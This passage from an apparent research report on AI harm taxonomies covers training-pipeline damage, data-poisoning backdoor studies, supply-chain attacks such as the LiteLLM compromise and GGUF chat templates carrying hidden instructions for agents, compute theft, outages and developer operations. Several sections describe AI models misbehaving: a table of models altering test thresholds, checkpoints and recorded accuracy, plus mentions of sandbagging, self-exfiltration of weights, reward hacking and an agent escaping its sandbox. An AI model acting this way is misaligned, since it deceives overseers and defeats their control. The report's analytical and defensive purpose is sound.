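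These figures measure how often people raised the subject, but not whether Claude's answers were correct. Multiplying them by the error rates from the outside test would be a mistake, because the testers' questions were not a sample of what Claude's users ask. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis without access to the conversations, and the company decides which results to publish.

Lawsuits can provide more detail about a single case. A claimant has to describe an injury and name a defendant, and a court may order the company to hand over conversations it would otherwise keep private. But the claimant's account is one-sided, and a settlement can end the case before a court decides what caused the injury. Lawsuits are also expensive, so their number is a poor guide to how common a harm is.

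### Harm that users miss or cannot explain

Users can only complain about harm they notice. A voter given the wrong deadline has no reason to doubt it until it is too late, and someone who skips an election because of a false answer may never learn the truth. Discrimination is even harder to notice because each user normally sees only their own answers. Li and colleagues suggest that users mostly report immediately apparent problems, such as factual errors and service disruptions. The small share of complaints about fairness is therefore weak evidence that unfair treatment is rare.

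Slow psychological harm is harder to identify. NIST points out that the idea of harm assumes a baseline, meaning how things would have gone without the harmful factor. The baseline for a missed deadline is fairly clear, since the voter could have checked the official website. It is much less clear for someone who grows lonelier over a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot. Loneliness may have led the person to the chatbot, and illness or job loss may have made it worse. These causes may not appear in the transcript, which covers only a small part of the person's life.

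A long-term comparison of similar people who do and do not use chatbots would help separate these causes. Complaints, accuracy tests and company logs do not provide that comparison. Reports of grief after a model update are somewhat better evidence of cause, because the distress follows a specific event. But these reports concern the loss of a familiar chatbot, so they provide little evidence about whether the earlier relationship was harmful.

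Counts of conversations about self-harm have the same limitation. A high count may mean that many people in distress turn to chatbots, that chatbots make some people's distress worse, or both. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how each person was doing before the conversation and what happened afterwards.

People harmed by a model they never used may have no conversation to show anyone. The patient in NIST's example may not know that the doctor relied on a model. In the Washington Post's test, Claude produced a guide that listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office, and those politicians would not see it unless somebody showed it to them. A person in a fake sexual image may suffer immediate or prolonged emotional harm, and NIST warns that such images can also endanger people's physical safety. The victim may know about the image but not which product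 made it. Any record a company has of the request is under the account of the person who made the image.

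## Harms to the training pipeline and third-party components

A training pipeline can be damaged long before the model has any users. The developer loses time, money or a usable model, and the damage harms users only if it is still present at release. Third-party components, such as code libraries and downloaded models, can introduce the same damage and spread it to thousands of other organisations that use them.

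### Damage inside the pipeline

Training data is the text, images or other examples from which a model learns. Labels are the answers or categories that people or software attach to those examples, such as "abusive" or "harmless" for a message. Training code reads the examples and adjusts the model's weights. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training so that it can restart after an interruption. Evaluation results are the test scores that the developer uses to compare versions and decide on a release.

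Any of these can go wrong through tampering, an accident, or damage the model does during its own training. The last can happen when a model is learning to program, because the training machine runs the model's code to score its answers, and that code may do more than solve the exercise. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible damage into ten categories. The last column of the table gives examples from the paper, and the other two give invented ones.

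| Part of the pipeline | Deliberate tampering | Accident | Damage by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider plants false pages where a web crawler will collect them | A copying fault puts doses beside the wrong medicines | The model adds test questions to the training set |
| Labels | A hired annotator marks abusive messages as harmless | Annotators misread unclear instructions | No separate category |
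| Training and test code | An intruder alters a script | A programmer introduces a bug | The model lowers the pass mark from 0.8 to 0.75 |
| Checkpoints | An intruder swaps a saved file | A disk error damages the file | The model overwrites the best checkpoint with random data |
| Evaluation results | An intruder raises a score | Two runs' results get mixed up | The model changes a recorded accuracy from 75% to 99% |

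Six of the ten categories concern files: metrics, data, code, checkpoints, system logs, and configuration files, which hold settings such as time limits. Labels probably have no separate category because they are part of the data. Three more categories concern the machine, whose processors, storage or memory the model's code can use up, stopping other work. The tenth is sending internal data to an outside server.

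All ten entries on this list describe harm to the developer, such as a model deleting its own checkpoint. This is unusual among AI taxonomies, which more often describe harm to people outside the company.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. Stricter access rules may stop an intruder but won't help annotators who misunderstand their instructions. Isolating the machine that runs a model's code limits what the model can damage but does nothing about false pages on the web. However, the cause may not be clear from the damaged file. A developer who finds 300 wrong labels can't tell from the labels alone whether somebody was careless or wanted the model to miss certain kinds of abuse. Logs of who changed what would help, unless the intruder or model altered them too.

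### Poisoning with 250 documents

Data poisoning has received more attention than other harms to the pipeline, partly because an attacker may not need access to the developer's computers. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. Tampering with later stages usually requires access that the public doesn't have.

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. Anthropic considers this unrealistic for large models, because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is more poisoned text than is ever likely to exist. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be safer because they train on more of it.

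Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They put malicious documents into the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Their models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case the model produced gibberish, which is harmless but easy to measure.

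About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the study's co-authors, point out that the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If the attack's success had depended on the share of poisoned documents in the training data, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 on the largest.

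*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the 250 documents at about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A hundred documents were generally too few. The experiments showed a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

Given these numbers, spot checks look weak. If the poisoned documents are of average length, a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random from the largest training set has about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one of them. For an even chance, the reviewer would have to read more than 430,000. A larger training set makes the search harder without requiring more work from the attacker.

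It's less clear what an attacker could achieve with so few documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones, and that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data. It concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complex. That seems right. The experiments are good evidence that size doesn't protect a model, but they don't show much about the harm an attacker could do.

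*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes two other studies of data poisoning from the same year. Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can get into realistic pipelines for collecting web text, so an attacker does not necessarily need the developer to choose a bad dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues found that a backdoor's trigger need not appear in the training text, so searching the data for a suspicious phrase may find nothing. Earlier studies looked only at what chatbots wrote, but *Agentic Backdoors* studies agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. It investigates whether poison in the pretraining data can survive all of an agent's later training and still cause an action after release.

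*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with a more general kind of damage. It measures how well models of four sizes predict clean text after training on data that includes either gibberish or French text in answer to English documents. Its theory has different scaling exponents in different regimes, so no single rule relates scale to damage. The near-constant number of documents in the backdoor experiments may therefore not apply to other kinds of poisoning.

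### Why ordinary tests can miss the damage

A backdoored model can answer thousands of test questions correctly if none contains the trigger. Measuring how well a model predicts clean text can show a general decline in quality, but a fault that appears only after a rare phrase will hardly affect the average.

Further training may not remove behaviours that a model learned from poisoned pretraining data. According to *Agentic Backdoors*, two 2025 studies found that such behaviours survived two common forms of later training, one using example answers and the other using preferences between answers. A developer who buys or downloads a base model and trains it further may therefore inherit a fault that neither the developer nor the model's supplier intended.

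Other damage raises test scores. If test questions get into the training data, the model may remember the answers and score higher than it otherwise would. The developer sees apparent progress and has no obvious reason to investigate. A model that changes its recorded accuracy from 75% to 99% also appears to have improved when it has not. To get the true score, somebody would have to rerun the test on a separate machine with a clean copy of the code. Adding more questions would not help, because the recorded score would still be false.

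Accidents can go unnoticed because a test is too narrow, as in the invented pharmacy case. Comparing the new model with the old one would not help if both had been trained on the same faulty file.

A developer can also check the pipeline directly by recording where each file came from and comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with an earlier one. Any change to the file produces a different code. The comparison therefore reveals a checkpoint that somebody swapped after its fingerprint was recorded, but not a dataset that was already wrong when the developer first recorded it.

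### How security lists cover outside components

Companies that build on other people's software usually consult security lists. Three of the best known are MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US nonprofit; the Top 10 lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software risks; and NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares all three with a new framework from Cisco, a maker of networking and security products.

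| Area | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Whole lifecycle | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful content | No | Partial | No | Yes |

Cisco made these ratings in December 2025 and gave its own framework a "yes" in all seven areas it assessed, including the four shown here. NIST published a newer draft on classifying attacks in November 2026, so the NIST rating may need revising. But the blanks for harmful content in ATLAS and OWASP fit the older division between lists that start from assets and lists that start from people.

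Cisco's framework has a separate taxonomy for the supply chain, with four groups:

| Group | Threat types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact and format vulnerabilities | 7 | Model files with hidden programs; altered descriptions of a file |
| Model manipulation and tampering | 5 | Poisoned training data; altered labels; altered weights |
| Dependency and distribution compromise | 5 | Malicious software packages; misleading names; compromised release systems |
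| Operational and runtime threats | 5 | Unauthorized access; data theft; tampering with records |

The total is 22 threat types, although the text lists six runtime threats but gives their number as five. The larger problem is that the groups overlap. The runtime group describes what happens when a compromised component runs, while the other three describe how it became compromised. A model file that contains a hidden program and steals data therefore belongs in two groups.

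Chang and colleagues also define the artifact and manipulation groups as intentional acts, so their list includes altered labels but not labels that annotators got wrong. This is reasonable for a security framework, which is meant to stop attackers. But a developer who used it as a complete list of pipeline risks would have nowhere to record the pharmacy's shifted column or a damaged disk.

None of the groups identifies a victim. Cisco covers harmful content in another taxonomy with 25 categories and notes that an attack can lead to such content. A company could record both the attack and its result, as long as it links the two records.

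### Reported weaknesses in 75 projects

Threat lists describe what could happen but do not count known weaknesses in real software. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 529 vulnerabilities, or exploitable flaws, in 75 popular projects for building or running language models. The vulnerability reports dated from January 2023 to October 2024 and came from public databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software.

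The study divides the software into three layers. The application layer, which includes gateways, chat interfaces and tools that link several model requests, had 50.3% of the vulnerabilities. The model layer, which includes software for training and running models, had 42.7%. The data layer had the remaining 7%.

The data layer here consists mainly of software that stores and searches documents for a model to consult, so its small share does not mean that training data is safe. A false page in a training set would not count as a vulnerability in any of these projects. The shares also depend on where people looked for flaws. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, which left 597 reports, 397 of them from huntr. They later excluded some of the 597 for lack of detail or relevance. A project that attracts many people paid to find flaws will probably have more known vulnerabilities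 than an equally weak project that nobody examines.

The causes are often ordinary software problems. Poor control of resources, such as memory, files and network connections, accounted for 45.7% of the vulnerabilities. Another 25.1% came from software that used input or a model's output without first making it safe. A company could therefore lose data through a badly written program used alongside its model, even if the model itself works well.

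Fixes were available for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities. Of these, 8% did not work properly, and 34 vulnerabilities came back. The other 229 had no fix at the time of Wang and colleagues' study. Some projects may have repaired them since, but a user who had updated everything at the time would still have been running software with known flaws.

When two of the researchers first labeled a sample of these reports separately, their agreement score was 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement. After discussing the rules, they reached 0.91 on another sample. This suggests that trained people can apply such categories consistently, but that companies should not expect two untrained employees to produce comparable records.

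### How weak models spread into other software

A weakness in a downloaded model matters more if other people build on that model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026. The database flagged three kinds of problem: files that can run unwanted code when a program opens them, backdoors in a model's design, and unsafe operations while the model runs.

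The study searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of these models. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%), which together appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 repositories. Nguyen and colleagues also found 419 models that other developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones, 185 software packages, and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face.

A single component can spread widely. For example, one small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. Developers had made 24 other models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe file format. It was also part of 82 public applications, whose users might never have heard of it.

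A model's name can appear in a repository without the model ever having run or harmed anyone. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, an unsafe file poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. Some flagged files may also be poorly designed but not malicious. The search also could not cover private code, where companies keep much of their software. The figures are therefore a good guide to how far the models had spread in public code, but they cannot show how many companies were vulnerable.

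Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, to learn what developers did with the models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included code that checked a model's origin or made it safe before use. Developers often relied on a framework's default settings or switched off a protection. Hugging Face can put a warning on a model's page, but a program that downloads the model automatically does not read the page.

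### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets applications use more than a hundred models through one interface. It needs access keys for the model providers. Keeping these keys in one place is convenient for a deployer, but a single compromise can then expose accounts with several providers.

On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM through the company's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's account of the event, traces it to May 27, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the key had to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled it. The attacker used the key on October 10 and eventually gained control of LiteLLM's code repositories.

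LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, which might have made the release harder, but it had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster. Wang notes that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway. Cancelling the key in May would have been a much simpler defence.

The malicious version went online at about 11:40 UTC. The LiteLLM team noticed it shortly before 13:00, and by 13:23 the Python Package Index, a public site for software packages, had stopped distributing it. Removing the ready-to-run versions took until 14:20, because the team had to wake the people with access to them.

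This was a fairly quick response, but many copies had already been downloaded. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads from the security company Wiz. Over about two hours, that is roughly 400 a minute. Companies often use automated systems that install the latest release when they build their software, so nobody would have to choose the new version.

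The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that the malware could collect cloud logins, private keys, browser data and login files for AI development tools. It could also take the access keys and model settings stored in a company's gateway. Martin reports that, according to Microsoft, the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. A company that had installed LiteLLM for a small experiment could therefore lose the keys to unrelated systems.

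The attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service within about four and a half hours of the upload, checking which AI models each account could use. Criminals can run models on such accounts at the owners' expense, so the first sign of harm may be an unexpected charge from a cloud provider that was never breached.

By October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. One company may download a package many times, so there may be fewer victims than the 49,000 downloads suggest. But the harm could also reach more than 49,000 systems, since a single infected computer may hold keys for dozens of others. A reliable count would require companies to check what each computer had access to and whether anyone had used its keys.

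It was also LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that malicious releases from March may have exposed logins from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build systems. The title is more definite than this finding, and even confirmed exposure would not establish that a thief used a login.

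### Malicious model files on Hugging Face

The model files reported in November 2026 reached far fewer people. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. Düzgün attributes them to two uploaders.

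Two of the models contained a trojan, a disguised program that gives an outsider control of a computer. It could record keystrokes, steal some saved passwords and watch through a webcam. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a program. Düzgün could not obtain a copy of that program, so what it would have done is unknown.

The uploaders put the hidden instructions in the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, so they did not need to change the weights. A test of the model's knowledge or reasoning could therefore give normal results. Other researchers had demonstrated this weakness in 2025, but Düzgün found it exploited in real attacks.

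The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. Despite the word "victims" in the title, Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case, adds that the number of infected computers is unknown. The user had to run a command to start the trojan, which was in two of the files; downloading or opening either file was not enough.

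Düzgün's count of five models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, isn't directly comparable with the 16,977 flagged models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Düzgün counted malicious files in a single format, whereas the security database also flagged files with features that an attacker could exploit. Neither figure gives the chance of downloading something dangerous, because that depends on which models people choose. For example, one malicious release of LiteLLM, a popular component, had about twenty times as many downloads in two hours as all five of Düzgün's models together.

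One uploader published the files with the trojan on November 22 and 24, but added the instructions that made the model ask users to start it only on November 26. Someone who inspected the chat template on the first day would have found nothing suspicious, even though the trojan was already elsewhere in the file. KIberblick recommends checking every new version and recording its fingerprint, but warns that a matching fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed.

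Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. That same day, KIberblick found an exact copy of one of the malicious files on Ollama, another service for sharing models, where the page showed 173 downloads. Disabling the original page could not remove the copies people had already downloaded from either site.

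## Harms to compute infrastructure

Compute infrastructure is the chips, data centres, networks and power that train and run models. It can be damaged or misused, for example when a fire damages a data centre or a faulty program uses up the available machines. Criminals can also use stolen access keys, like those the LiteLLM malware collected, to run their own work on it, which also harms whoever pays for the computing. Infrastructure can spread harm, because one failure can stop many services, and it can cause harm, because data centres use electricity and water and cause emissions. Many taxonomies cover only the environmental harm.

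### Coverage in the taxonomies

Security researchers are the most likely to treat computing infrastructure as something to protect. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of threats to AI agents. Its scheme records what a threat affects, including "system resources", which boundary it crosses, which security property it violates and in what kind of agent researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels on each of these dimensions, so the scheme can connect a malicious web page with the machine it overloads. It doesn't record the order of events or cover accidents such as cooling failures.

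| Scheme | Infrastructure as victim | Infrastructure as channel | Infrastructure as source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Attacks only | Badly vetted third-party components | Environmental impacts |
| The AI risk repository | Exploitable weaknesses in hardware | No heading of its own | Environmental harm |
| Weidinger and colleagues | No heading | No heading | Environmental harm |
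| Chen and colleagues | No heading | No heading | Environment and resources |
| Cui and colleagues | Hardware platforms, mainly their security | Faults traced from one module to another | No heading |
| Khan and Prithula | Data centres and cloud systems | No heading | Harm to natural systems |
| Baek and colleagues | System resources, if attacked | Boundaries that an attack crosses | Outside its scope |

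Khan and Prithula's scheme would record a flooded data centre whatever the cause, but it has no obvious way to link the flood to the services it stopped.

### Theft of computing time

A thief can steal computing time without touching a machine, usually by taking an access key. A program sends this string of characters with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. The provider charges for each token in the request and the answer, with higher prices for newer models.

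According to Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers set no limit on an account's use because a limit could interrupt a customer's work. They also send bills at regular intervals, so a thief can run up charges for a whole billing interval before the owner sees them.

The owner of the key normally pays the charges. Unit 42 reports that victims are unlikely to recover the money, and that the charges approached a million dollars in some of its cases. According to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

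These amounts probably aren't typical. Companies call in incident responders when a loss is serious, and they may mistake a $200 theft for a week of heavy use. Both firms also sell security services, so they may have a reason to emphasize large losses. Still, two separate sets of cases with similar losses are good evidence that the large thefts are real.

Much of the stolen computing goes to resellers, who offer access to leading models well below the official price. Many of their customers are developers looking for a bargain. The theft can harm these buyers too, as Unit 42 warns that a reseller may secretly give them a weaker model or search their conversations for sensitive data. Muncaster reports that criminals in the trade have begun to specialise, with some breaking into accounts and others reselling the access.

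The best-documented case comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, which disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its keys in March. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud machine, where a software flaw had disabled the login check without any warning. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits for free, but the developer supplied the computing and received nothing useful in return.

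METR gives several reasons why its staff did not notice the extra use sooner. They regularly ran huge tests and were used to odd errors about usage limits. METR's internal dashboard did not show all staff the requests that had hit those limits. Because METR was not paying, spending had no natural limit, and at the time nobody could set one on that kind of key. Staff eventually realised that the extra use was not part of any test. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

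#### Three breaches under one headline

Between October 30 and November 2, 2026, three software companies told customers about breaches. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers all three and also describes thefts of AI access. Only Northflank's breach has been publicly linked to stolen computing time.

Northflank hosts other companies' applications. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company's warning that customers should assume an intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and access keys. Customers then reported unauthorized use of their AI keys. Northflank told them to cancel the keys and check their usage and billing logs at the AI providers.

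As in the LiteLLM case, the strange charges would come from a provider that had not been broken into, and nobody could tell from them where the key had leaked.

*Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), a notice by the chief technology officer of Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers, reports that an intruder also accessed the environment variables of some customer organisations. The notice does not mention AI keys or charges. Theft of computing time could have followed, but the notice is not evidence that it did.

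In a breach at WorkOS, which sells login software, an AI agent took data, and nobody was trying to steal computing power. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, a security researcher was testing the agent when the agent escaped from its isolated environment and got into an internal WorkOS tool. It copied business contacts, account histories and parts of customer conversations. The researcher came forward after WorkOS announced the breach, and an independent forensics firm confirmed the researcher's account.

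A database that listed all three under "theft of AI access" in early November would now need to move WorkOS to another category and should probably mark Trigger.dev as unknown.

#### Using the victim's own machines

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running AI models inside cloud systems the group had broken into. The victim supplies the computing power. Outsiders also have less opportunity to monitor what the group does with the models, because its requests don't go through an AI company's service, where the company could examine them.

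A breach at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, is harder to classify. Intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and on October 24 they used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the program led to further exposure of customers' data. The intruders used computing without permission, but the more serious loss may have been the data.

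### Outages and physical damage

Attackers cause fewer major cloud outages than security lists might suggest. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. The hypothetical cooling failure, which fits few taxonomies, is therefore a common kind of event.

*OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation of its outage on November 21, 2026. Routine maintenance made both read replicas of a database, the copies that answer lookups, fail at the same time. The system that checks users' identities across OpenAI's products relies on that database. For 211 minutes, people had trouble logging in, holding conversations, uploading files and using voice mode, and software that relied on OpenAI's API failed too. The 75% in the title was the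 peak failure rate, not the average.

The models were unreachable because a much more ordinary component, shared by all the services, had stopped working. The models could have been in perfect condition. The same maintenance job disabled both copies of the database, so having a second copy did not help.

#### Three services on one morning

On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages at around the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' explanations:

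- Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue for errors on Claude's website, API and coding and work tools. It said the impact had ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time.
- SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.
- OpenAI reported a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. A second period of errors followed later.

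SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure harmed other companies that relied on the centre. It is unclear whether the failure caused the trouble at Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither Xinhua nor CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found public confirmation of a common cause. OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate fault, but Anthropic's "infrastructure issue" is too vague a description to show whether its fault was related.

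An incident database could reasonably list one, two or three events for that morning. The timing alone is weak evidence of a shared cause, because large online services often have faults and some will overlap by chance.

Outages at their suppliers can also harm AI developers. Haranas includes OpenAI among the organisations affected by a Microsoft outage in November, along with schools, governments and police departments. This is one result of many companies relying on a few suppliers.

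#### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third facility in Bahrain. According to Amazon, as quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and in some cases the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

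AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones. These are physically separate groups of data centres that can take over from each other if one has a fire or loses power. But zones in the same region are within about 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for one military campaign to hit several. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, causing standard recovery plans to fail. Customers who kept their backup in another zone in the same region could lose both copies of a service, while those with a backup in Europe could switch to it.

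Chan describes the disruption as localised and limited, while TeleGeography describes massive outages. The two descriptions are compatible, because the damage was severe within the region and spread little beyond it. Chan contrasts the disruption with earlier AWS software failures that caused trouble worldwide.

Repairs took far longer than for a software fault. On April 30, Amazon said restoring the UAE operations would take several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 services there were still disrupted. OpenAI's database failure, by comparison, affected its main products but was over in an afternoon. The UAE outage would therefore rank above OpenAI's by duration but below it by reach.

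### Direct footprint and systemic environmental risk

Infrastructure can harm the environment even when it works perfectly. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment from Germany's computer science society, distinguishes two kinds of harm. One is AI's direct footprint, which comes from making, running and discarding the hardware. This includes mining metals, manufacturing chips, building data centres, supplying them with electricity and water, and dealing with electronic waste.

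Systemic environmental risk comes mainly from building AI into the economy and society. Schön and colleagues use the term for harms that cross from one sector to another and grow through feedback, sometimes irreversibly. They trace these harms through three levels:

- Structural conditions make harm more likely. They include concentrated power, limited governance, market pressure and a lack of transparency.
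- Amplifying mechanisms enlarge it. One is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it. Another is path dependency, in which early choices become hard to reverse.
- The resulting impacts include depleted resources, toxic pollution, the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge, and ecosystems and communities that recover less easily from shocks.

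Suppose an oil company uses a model to find deposits more cheaply and then pumps more oil. The model's electricity use is part of the direct footprint, while the emissions from the additional oil are part of the systemic risk. Those emissions don't come from a data centre, but they could be much larger than the emissions from the model's electricity use. NIST's category for environmental impacts would fit the electricity use better than the additional oil.

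The word "systemic" also causes confusion. A small model could pose a systemic environmental risk in Schön and colleagues' sense if enough oil companies used it, but it would not meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

Schön and colleagues' framework is more useful for separating these harms than for estimating their size. It comes from a literature review in which one author selected the sources, and its case studies on farming, oil and gas, and waste each draw on two interviews. They present the cases as illustrations and do not claim to show how common such harms are.

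The direct footprint is easier to quantify, but the available figures don't isolate AI well. Schön and colleagues cite Google's disclosure that its company-wide emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. They also cite an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that data centres worldwide needed about 60 gigawatts in 2023 and could need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity by then. Gigawatts measure the power the centres need at one time, so the estimate doesn't give their yearly electricity use, which also depends on how heavily the machines run.

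### What an operator can measure

A company that runs infrastructure can measure load, faults and its own costs well. OpenAI could time its outage to the minute and calculate the proportion of requests that failed. Amazon could list the services that were still disrupted in the UAE. Northflank's engineers reviewed a security alert one minute after it arrived and made a first fix 18 minutes later, according to Bot Mutiny.

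The load on a system is a poor indicator of what the system is being used for. METR's stolen key was used heavily, but METR's legitimate tests also produced heavy use. WorkOS found its breach because an employee noticed unusually high use of a connected system. By then, five days had passed since the agent's first access, and it had finished copying records in bulk. Its earlier, lighter use had not stood out. A load monitor may not detect an intruder who keeps use within the normal range.

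An operator could learn more by examining what customers run, but that might mean reading their private data. Even then, the operator may not be able to tell whether the use is authorised, because a request to summarise a report looks the same whether it comes from a key's owner or from someone who bought access from a thief.

Harm to the people a cloud company's customers serve is even harder to measure. If a cloud failure stops a pharmacy's chatbot, the cloud company can record a failed request, but it can't tell whether the person then asked a pharmacist or guessed the dose. OpenAI's failure rate likewise counts a failed request for a joke the same as a failed urgent medical question.

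Estimates of financial cost have a similar gap. Haranas cites a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a research firm, in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. An operator can add up its own repairs, refunds and lost sales. But it would need a shop's records to include what the shop lost when it could not take orders, and the shop may not know of the data centre that failed.

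## Harms to developer operations

Developer operations are a model developer's internal research, testing, security and release work, along with its own use of models. An outsider, an employee or one of the developer's own models can damage that work. In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that a failure inside a test could also harm organisations that had no part in the test.

### What a developer can lose

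When a thief copies a model's weights, the developer still has its own copy and its services keep running, but it loses control over who uses the model. It cannot cancel the stolen weights as it could a stolen access key. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that whoever holds a copy can train away its safety measures and run it without the developer's safeguards.

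Some employees and contractors already have access to model weights, so they may not need to break in to steal them. A model could also copy its own weights to an outside machine if it had access to them and a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes defences that help in all these cases. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a person or a model to send files out.

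Research and safety tests are useful only if their results are accurate. An employee who wanted a release to go ahead could alter a score. A model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. If the developer then used that model to help train or test its successor, it could compromise that work too.

Mistakes can also spoil research. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. The company also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, which safety researchers want to read. In April, the company froze changes to its main training environments for about a month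 and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. These problems caused immediate delays and took up staff time, but their effect on the finished models is harder to determine.

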